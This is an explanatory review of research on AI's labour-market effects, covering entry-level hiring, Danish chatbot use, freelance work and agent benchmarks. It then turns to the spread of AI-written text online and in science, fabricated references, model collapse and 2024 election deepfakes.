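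In a summary published alongside their revised paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote about whether AI is behind the changes: "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." The decline was sharpest in the states that use Claude most, but the firms in ADP's data are anonymous, so the team can't check whether the ones that adopted AI are the ones that cut hiring. Researchers in Denmark have tested for the same pattern with data on actual AI use.

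### A smaller gap in national data

The ADP sample isn't a miniature of the American economy. It has too many large firms and too many workers in exposed occupations. The team compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. These are the differences in employment growth between the most and least exposed 22–25-year-olds:

| Sector | ADP | Government survey |
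|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The two sources give similar figures for professional and financial services. Across all sectors, however, the government figure is small enough that it could be due to chance. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains some of the discrepancy, but using unweighted counts only moves the overall figure to −4.7 points. The decline in white-collar industries is therefore fairly well established, but the 19% figure probably overstates the gap for the country as a whole.

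### Fewer people getting in

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas looked at how young people were leaving these occupations or failing to enter them. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The survey follows the same people for several months, so researchers can distinguish someone who lost a job from someone who never got one. Atkinson and Yamco sorted occupations into thirds by exposure and averaged over twelve months to reduce noise.

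The share of employed 20–24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Young workers in these occupations did not become unemployed more often than before. Among unemployed people, the job-finding rate for the young, most exposed group moved in line with those of other groups. The difference was among people entering from outside the workforce, such as students, whose chance of going straight into an exposed job has dropped by more than three percentage points since November 2023. Atkinson and Yamco say this is not typical of a business cycle.

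A fall in hiring can shrink a young workforce quite quickly without any layoffs. For example, a firm with 1,000 employees aged 22 to 25 might hire 250 people at 22 every year while another 250 turn 26. If it cuts hiring to 220 a year, it will have 880 employees in that age group after four years, a fall of 12%.

Unemployment statistics are bad at detecting a loss of entry-level jobs. The survey behind them classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the job they want. A computer science graduate who can't find work as a programmer might be recorded as an unemployed waiter. If she stops looking for work, she no longer counts as unemployed, and if she goes back to waiting tables, she counts as employed. A steady unemployment rate among programmers is therefore weak evidence that AI hasn't reduced entry-level programming jobs.

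People aged 20–24 are also only about 9% of the labour force, so even if the whole 0.9-point decline had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.1 points (Atkinson and Yamco round it up to 0.1). The national rate could therefore stay almost flat even if first office jobs became noticeably harder to get.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoid some of these problems by looking at recent graduates as a group, whatever job they last held. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't classed as unemployed makes the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase that summer either. A large rise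 in graduate joblessness is therefore unlikely. This is consistent with the payroll data, because graduates who settle for less exposed work are still employed.

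## Job effects where AI use is observed: Denmark, American firms and freelance platforms

The American payroll records behind the 19% gap show how many people worked in each occupation, but not whether their employers used AI. Two accounting firms might both hire fewer trainees than in 2022, even though one has built a chatbot into its work and the other has banned chatbots. An exposure score treats the firms alike, so the decline looks like an effect of AI. Someone who knew that only one firm used AI would look for another cause, such as a shortage of clients.

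AI use is hard to measure. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from a Stanford research institute, reports that about 20% of US firms tell the Census Bureau they use AI, while over 40% of US workers in a household survey say they use generative AI at work. Large firms adopt AI more often, which explains part of the gap, and employees can use a chatbot without their employer knowing.

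### Danish workers and their workplaces

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and occupations. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. All those invited worked in one of 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, accountants, customer support staff, journalists and teachers.

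By the second survey, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and 6% banned it. Where the employer did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use and provided a company chatbot and training, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. A firm's size, age and other recorded characteristics explained very little of the difference in policy within an occupation. This helps the study because otherwise similar employers chose different policies.

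Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings changed after November 2022, using records that run to December 2024.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Estimated effect | Effects ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' earnings | Users and non-users | About zero | Over 2% |
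| Total hours worked | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | About zero | Over 2% |
| Early-career workers' share of jobs | Same workplaces | About zero | Over a third of a percentage point |
| Monthly job creation and destruction | Same workplaces | About zero | Over 0.5% of employment |

Earnings were also flat for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although the estimates for individual occupations are much less precise. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average time saving of 3%, which wouldn't raise pay much even if employers passed all of it on to workers.

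The result for early-career workers is the most important one for the debate about entry-level jobs. Their employment fell in several of the exposed Danish occupations, much as it did in the United States, but it didn't fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Early-career workers held about 8% of the jobs, and that share dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard worked out the most that chatbots could have contributed, by assuming that every encouraging workplace had the largest decline their estimates allow:

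$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14 \text{ percentage points}$$

That is a little under a quarter of the decline, which isn't negligible, though it is an extreme case, since the best estimate is zero.

This kind of comparison can't detect an effect that is the same for users and non-users. If every law firm expected AI to do trainees' work by 2027 and stopped hiring trainees now, the firms that already used AI would look no different from the rest, even though expectations about AI had caused the whole decline. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

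Humlum and Vestergaard report some evidence against large effects of this kind. The exposed occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots hadn't changed what they earned. This evidence is fairly convincing for people who have jobs, but less convincing about a hiring freeze, because the survey only went to people already working in these occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible cause of the early-career decline.

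Chatbots did change people's work. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks where the employer did nothing, compared with about 17% where the employer was active. Many of these tasks involved checking the chatbot's output or fitting it into existing systems. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from dealing with students who had used them.

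Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings, but too few switched to affect the average. Chatbots may have helped them into better jobs, or people who had just changed jobs may have found chatbots more useful.

### American firms that recruit for AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reached a different result for the United States. They had no survey of AI use, so they inferred it from job adverts:

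1. They searched 199 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", and found 603,152 that contained at least one.
2. A language model read those adverts and picked out 131,845 for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work.
3. Any firm that had posted at least one such advert by March 2025 counted as an adopter.

This gave 10,433 adopters out of about 281,000 firms. The adopters were 3.7% of firms but had 16% of the jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger then used LinkedIn profiles to track junior and senior employment at each firm, with an algorithm that grades seniority by job title, work history and age.

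In the May 2026 version of the study, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of the start of 2023. Senior employment kept growing as before. The junior decline was steeper in occupations more exposed to AI. It came from reduced hiring, and juniors at these firms became less likely to leave.

The decline began in early 2023, which is a little odd because only about 500 of the eventual adopters had posted their first integrator advert by then, judging by the earlier rate of roughly 30 a month. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work soon. If the firms overestimated how soon, the decline could be temporary.

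A second test measured time from each firm's first advert instead of from the release of ChatGPT. Junior employment did not differ significantly from that at other firms in the two years before the advert. It began to fall about six months after the advert and was 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence that adoption itself matters, but it fits less well with the idea that firms cut jobs in advance, since those cuts should have appeared before the advert.

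Adopters are also unusual firms. They average 546 employees, against 108 at other firms, and 24% are in the information sector, against 6% of other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, allowed for trends in each industry, and found no sign that juniors at adopters were more sensitive to interest rates. These checks address the most obvious alternative explanations, but they don't rule out that firms already reorganising around a smaller, more experienced staff also chose to invest in AI.

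### Can both studies be right?

Statistical noise doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. If Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots had cut early-career jobs by 9% and left other jobs alone, the early-career share of jobs would have fallen from 8% to about 7.3%. That drop is about twice the largest decline consistent with the Danish estimates.

The most likely explanation is that the studies measure different kinds of AI adoption. Over two-fifths of Danish employers in these occupations encourage staff to use chatbots, which takes little effort. Under 4% of American firms in the sample had advertised for someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI, which is a much bigger commitment. Plausibly, only this second kind of adoption reduced hiring. However, the Danish study found no effect even at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot,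 although that still falls short of redesigning the work.

Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job adverts are a good guide to who uses general-purpose tools like chatbots. Hosseini and Lichtinger accept that their method misses "silent" adoption by employees. They argue that this puts some AI users in the comparison group and makes the estimated effect too small. Their argument holds if silent use also reduces junior hiring, but the Danish results suggest it may not.

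The studies also cover different groups of workers. About 41% of employees at the average American firm that adopted AI count as "junior", compared with the 8% who count as early-career in Denmark. Differences in national institutions seem a weaker explanation, since hiring and firing are nearly as easy in Denmark as in the United States.

Two other American studies cited by SIEPR found no harm from adoption. Liu and Webber, in a Federal Reserve note, found no sign that adopting AI had reduced firms' job postings. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens studied spending by firms that use Ramp, an expense-management company, and found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after a firm adopted AI, with the biggest spenders driving the growth. But growing firms have more money for AI, and Ramp's customers lean towards technology. Total employment can also rise while junior hiring falls, so the Ramp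 finding doesn't contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger.

### National employment and wages

Even if Hosseini and Lichtinger are right, the effect would be hard to see in national figures. Adopters have 16% of the jobs in their sample and roughly 41% of those jobs are junior, so a 9% cut comes to:

$$0.16 \times 0.41 \times 0.09 \approx 0.6\% \text{ of all jobs in the sample}$$

Unsurprisingly, then, researchers who look at the whole economy find little effect. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) tracked the share of workers in each occupation. These shares were changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change had started before generative AI became widespread. The study found no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the 33 months after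 ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. Yale Budget Lab's October 2026 update still found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results are good evidence against mass displacement so far. But they can't rule out harm to beginners, because the occupational mix stays the same if a firm hires an experienced programmer instead of a new graduate.

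Unemployment figures are less consistent. SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) finds that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. SIEPR's use of an exposure score from 2021, before ChatGPT, may partly explain this difference. Kaymak traces the rise to people taking longer to find new jobs and finds no increase in the rate of job loss. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

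New graduates may be worse off than their unemployment rate suggests. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, groups graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with the findings of Fairlie and Wu, who looked at unemployment among recent graduates of all majors combined. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely, so AI isn't the only possible explanation.

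Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davis, which found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there hadn't fallen. One might expect wages to fall if AI were making workers in those sectors much less valuable. One possible reason they didn't is that AI makes experienced workers more productive while replacing some beginners. Average wages can also mislead when the mix of workers changes. For example, a team of five seniors earning $100,000 and five juniors earning $60,000 has an average wage of $80,000. If two juniors leave and aren't replaced, the average rises to $85,000 without anyone getting a raise.

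### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Freelance work should react to AI faster than ordinary employment, because clients hire for one project at a time and can stop without laying anyone off. The early studies found effects within months. Platform records don't show whether a client used AI instead, so researchers compared types of projects that AI could do with types it couldn't.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, a large American platform. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than freelancers in other fields. Freelancers with strong records were not protected, and the best may have lost more than the rest. At American firms, by contrast, senior staff did better. One reason may be that senior employees also manage people and deal with clients, while a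 top freelance writer mostly sells better writing, an advantage that chatbots reduce.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted the projects that clients posted on another large platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to posts for work that relied more on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared. These declines are much larger than the 2% on Upwork, but the two studies count different things. Many posts never lead to a contract, and if some freelancers leave the platform, those who stay share the remaining work.

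Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, found that demand for writing and translation fell by 20–50% relative to the earlier trend, while demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled.

All these results are now dated because they concern the models of 2022 and 2023, which could draft a product description but couldn't complete a large project from the client's brief to the finished files.

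### AI agents on real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can do freelancers' work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

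A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that 41.3% of freelancers will lose their work. Agents still fail on most projects, and someone has to find out which ones. Suppose a freelancer charges $H$ for a project, while trying an agent first and checking the result costs $c$. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the client hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the expected cost is:

$$c + (1-p)H$$

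With a $200 freelancer and $40 for the attempt and the check, trying the agent first gives these results:

| Agent's success rate | Expected cost | Compared with hiring the freelancer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $235 | $35 more |
| 21% | $198 | $2 less |
| 41.3% | $157 | $43 less |

The prices are invented, but the pattern is general. Until the agent's success rate reaches some threshold, a sensible client ignores it, so better AI has no effect on freelancers. Above that threshold, the client tries the agent on every project, and the freelancer loses the ones it completes. A study conducted before the threshold was reached could correctly find no effect, but it would be a poor guide to what happens afterward.

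Checking may cost much more than this for work whose faults are hard to see, such as structural drawings for a building. The projects in the index also come with a complete brief, whereas many real clients work out what they want by talking to the freelancer.

### More code, fewer extra releases

In software, a large gain on one task can shrink before it reaches the final product. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that year that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

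A release also requires people to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose writing code used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases in a given time becomes:

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.30$$

In this example, 180% faster coding yields 30% more releases. This mechanism may not fully explain the real study's results, since some of the extra coding activity may have been of little value. But the arithmetic shows why a firm whose programmers write nearly three times as much code may still need most of them. The weak growth in downloads is a worse sign for their jobs, because it suggests customers may not want much more software.

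Measured job losses can also lag behind what AI can do because firms are slow to change. They may need to buy new systems, rewrite procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

The Danish records end in December 2024 and the American firm records in March 2025, months before the best agent could complete one in forty of the index's projects. Both studies may therefore understate AI's current effect on jobs. The newer national figures give some reason to doubt that this effect has become large, but they don't show who uses AI, and even Yale's October 2026 update came before the 41.3% result. Repeating the Danish survey with records from 2026 and 2027 would be a much better test.

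## AI-written text on the web and in science

The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were more concerned about false information than about any other danger on the survey's list. Much of the text that might contain false information is public, so researchers can at least count how much of it AI writes. The largest count puts the share at about a quarter of web pages in August 2026. All such counts are estimates because AI text is rarely labeled.

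### Detectors and telltale words

A classifier, or detector, scores one document at a time. Some detectors, such as Pangram, learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable the text is to a language model. All of them flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. If $s$ is the true share of AI text, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share a detector flags is $o = sd + (1-s)f$, which rearranges to:

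$$s = \frac{o - f}{d - f}$$

If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, the true share of AI pages is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 17.6%. The correction matters most when AI text is rare. If the same detector flagged 6% of pages, the true share would be about 1.2%.

A detector can be good enough to estimate how much text is AI-written overall and still be poor evidence that a particular writer used AI. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives the example of a web where AI writes 5% of sites. A detector that caught all of those sites but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would be wrong about one in six of the sites it flagged.

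The other method compares word frequencies across thousands of documents without labeling any of them. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2024). Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak give "these" as an example in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). If the 2018 to 2022 trend had continued, 33% of abstracts would have contained the word in December 2025, but 50% did.

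The correction formula also applies here, with the 50% as $o$, the 33% as $f$, and the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain "these" as $d$. $d$ is unknown but can't exceed 100%, so AI must have helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts. To get closer to the true share, Holzwarth and colleagues count abstracts that contain any of a large set of such words. Nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one, which brings $d$ close to 100%. In simulations, this method came within two percentage points of the true share.

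Liang and colleagues instead estimate $d$ by having a language model produce text and counting its words. In a study included in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), they analyzed 1,121,912 scientific papers from January 2020 to September 2024 and found the most AI use in computer science. The weakness of this approach is that the estimate depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two such studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%.

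### A tenth or a third of English web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies much of the web about once a month. They estimate that AI had written or edited about 24% of pages by August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It varies a good deal between kinds of page:

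| Pages | AI-written or AI-edited, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

To measure false positives, the team ran its detectors on pages from before 2022, where almost every flag must be a mistake. The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. With an error rate that high, small changes in the rate can noticeably shift the bilingual estimate. If the detector catches 72.5% of AI text, raising the false-positive rate by two points lowers the estimate by about four points. The team allows for some drift in the error rates and adds a second detector, but its 95% interval for the whole web, 22.9% to 24.4%, still looks too narrow.

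The Pew Research Center got a much lower figure using the same main detector. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Pew didn't correct for the detector's errors, but doing so would close little of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72% of AI text, as it did in one of Visokay and colleagues' tests, the corrected share would be (10 − 1)/(72 − 1), or 12.7%. For the corrected share to reach 32.8%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI-written pages.

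Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in which pages the studies counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, and about 42% of captured pages failed their screening. The Pew Research Center also seems to have used a stricter cut-off for flagging a page, which it says it chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Until someone reconciles the two studies, any figure from a tenth to a third of English pages is defensible.

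Both studies include pages written long before ChatGPT, so the share among new pages is higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had written or helped write about 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025. Pew also found 35% among the pages in its July 2026 sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10–15% of pages have a date. The search-marketing firm Graphite reports that the AI share of new English articles has been roughly flat since early 2025. Even if that is right, the overall share will keep rising as new pages join the old human-written ones.

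### Newspapers and biomedical papers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, a total of 9.1%. Some of the team work for Pangram, but false positives can't explain much of this total, because the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT.

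AI use was much more common at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 (9.3% of articles) than at larger ones (1.7%). In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed AI use.

In biomedical science, AI assistance has become normal. Holzwarth and colleagues applied their word-frequency method to 1.19 million open-access papers:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
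| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

Earlier studies put the 2024 figure at 12–16%, mostly because they reported the raw gap in word use, which is a minimum estimate. The percentages for full papers are higher partly because a paper counts if AI helped with any part of it. In passages of equal length, signs of AI were about twice as common in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%).

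The main uncertainty is how scientists would write today without AI. They may have picked up words like "delves" from reading AI text, which would make the estimates too high, or they may avoid such words for fear of seeming to use AI. Surveys give the method some support. In one from mid-2025, over 70% of researchers said they used AI to help them write.

Much of this use may be harmless or even helpful. The 2025 estimate was 72% for papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers and 37% for papers from English-speaking countries. These figures count papers in which a chatbot only corrected the grammar the same as papers in which it invented the discussion section.

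### Whether AI text is less accurate

The best evidence of harm to accuracy comes from the newspaper study. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written for problems such as made-up quotes and wrong statistics. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. Small papers use more AI and probably have fewer editors, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

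Human-written articles probably still accounted for more of the errors, because there were so many more of them:

$$0.052 \times 0.41 \approx 2.1\% \qquad\qquad 0.909 \times 0.05 \approx 4.5\%$$

About 2.1% of all articles were AI-generated and contained a hallucinated claim, while 4.5% were human-written and contained one. These figures exclude mixed articles, and the second is uncertain because it is based on only five errors in 100. But if AI's share of articles more than doubled without better checking, AI would become the larger source of such claims.

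Dolezal and colleagues looked for the same problem across the web, but months with more AI text did not have a higher rate of false claims. However, they had 50 people check claims from five articles each, which is at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. A test that small could easily miss a real decline in accuracy. Most of the American adults they surveyed believed accuracy was getting worse.

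They did find that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages, and much more positive in tone. They suggest that AI is narrowing the range of ideas online. The kind of site may also contribute to these differences, because He and Govindan found that mostly AI-written sites are more likely to sell something, and sales pages tend to be cheerful and alike whoever writes them.

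### What people come across when they search

Most of the growth in AI text has been on obscure sites, where it does less harm because fewer people read it. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which estimates how much time someone who followed links at random would spend on each. AI had written or edited 11.6% of pages on the most prominent domains and 27.5% on the least prominent. The share across all pages was 24%. Weighting the results by PageRank instead of by number of pages lowers it to very roughly 16–21%, depending on the share in the middle ranks.

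Most people find websites by searching rather than by clicking links at random, and search results do include AI-written sites. In 2025, He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing. For about two-thirds of the questions, the top 20 results included at least one site whose text was mostly AI-written. The true figure is probably higher, because the detector misses text from the newest models and fewer than a third of the sites had enough text to classify. None of these studies covers social media feeds.

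Google now often answers searches with an AI-written summary. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) found these summaries on 13.7% of searches overall and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The cited pages didn't support 11% of the 98,020 separate claims in those summaries. An unsupported claim may still be true, but readers who trust the citation won't know that the claim lacks support. The cited sites were more credible on average than the ordinary results on the same page.

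AI summaries in search results may harm sites where people answer each other's questions. For *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), researchers typed the titles of 500 ordinary Reddit posts into Google. An AI summary appeared for 57% of them, and all of those summaries referred to Reddit content. People who get their answer on Google have less reason to visit Reddit, where they might have answered someone else's question. New questions on Stack Overflow, a similar site for programmers, have fallen steeply since ChatGPT's release, although they were already declining. If people ask chatbots instead, the answers stay private, so nobody else can correct or learn from them.

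### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated references are easier to count than other errors, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Two large audits find a steep rise in them, but their estimates of the scale differ enormously.

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a review by Topaz and colleagues of references in biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that they checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

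In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. Some real references always fail to match, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that 146,932 invented references entered these collections in 2025, assuming that trends up to August continued. For PubMed Central, which Topaz and colleagues also used, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years.

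Their methods explain at least part of the gap. Practical Neurology notes that the *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier and didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so the audit could detect it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. The *Lancet* figure is therefore a minimum. Zhao and colleagues searched more broadly, but they didn't confirm each case, and their total would be too high if authors had started citing more obscure real works.

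AI probably caused much of the increase, since papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may also have contributed. Most affected papers have only one or two invented references, which looks more like authors failing to check a chatbot's suggestions than wholesale fraud. But in a 2025 paper on a surgical technique for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues checked were fake.

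Reviewers and editors miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references were still there at publication. They also found that authors who cited non-existent papers had published less than comparable authors before 2023 but had caught up by 2025, which suggests that reviewers are facing more work from the people most likely to make this mistake. AI has sped up writing papers more than reviewing them, so the burden of review may well grow.

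### Model collapse

AI companies train new models largely on text from the web, so AI-written text published there becomes part of later models' training data. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when each generation is trained on output from earlier ones, an effect called model collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare material disappears first, because each generation samples it less often.

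Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model learns from 1,000 documents picked at random. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is:

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

A model whose training data never mentions a rare disease won't write about it. If each later model is trained only on the previous one's output, none of them will learn about the disease. A subject that appears in a tenth of documents has practically no chance of being lost this way, so the models continue to write fluently about common subjects while losing information about unusual ones.

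Keeping the original 1,000 documents in every training set prevents the loss, provided at least one of them mentions the disease. Adding even 100 new human-written documents in each generation would give the disease a roughly 10% chance of reappearing each time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replace real data, and reports that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

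Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) agrees that adding synthetic data to real data, instead of replacing the real data, reduces the problem, but warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions in use. The strictest counts any loss of performance compared with training on real data alone, so a model could meet it and still be very useful.

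The web so far looks more like the milder case. Old human pages are still there, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of all pages were written without AI. AI systems have also kept improving as AI text has spread, with results on the Remote Labor Index rising from 2.5% to 41.3%. That improvement is good evidence against a general collapse but weaker evidence against a loss of rare knowledge, which a test of ordinary freelance work would hardly measure.

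Languages with little text online are probably the most vulnerable. *Position* (2026) argues that generated text can more easily swamp a small stock of human writing, and that replacing what is lost costs more than the communities that speak these languages can usually afford. Nobody knows how far this has gone. Visokay and colleagues' main detector caught only 36% of the AI text in their non-English tests, and more than half of the non-English pages in their sample are in languages the tests didn't include.

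## Election deepfakes and political persuasion by chatbots

Elections are a better test of whether AI-generated content changes people's minds than counts of AI-written web pages, because election results are public and many researchers look for interference. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of the researchers were seriously concerned about false information. Researchers have since found many deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), but no election that deepfakes clearly decided. Chatbots have changed opinions much more in experiments, though mostly among people paid to talk to them.

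### The deepfakes of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University later checked such fears against WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 of the 78 cases involved no attempt to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out what he typed. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams, leaving 35 political deceptions worldwide.

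Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each deceptive case, making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A human impersonator could have recorded the best-known fake, a phone message in which President Biden seemed to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Ordinary editing also worked well. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris to make her seem to slur her words, and someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In one collection of false claims about the US election, such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-made content.

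This is good evidence that the known fakes didn't need AI, but weaker evidence of how many fakes there were, because the database contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported. The cost estimates are also for single items. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the Biden message took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. A campaign that wants one fake can easily afford $300 for a voice actor, but a separate version for each of 1,000 towns would cost $300,000 with actors and about $1,000 with AI.

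The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, monitored the 2024 elections and found just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The US campaign had far more, though the institute still considered the volume moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

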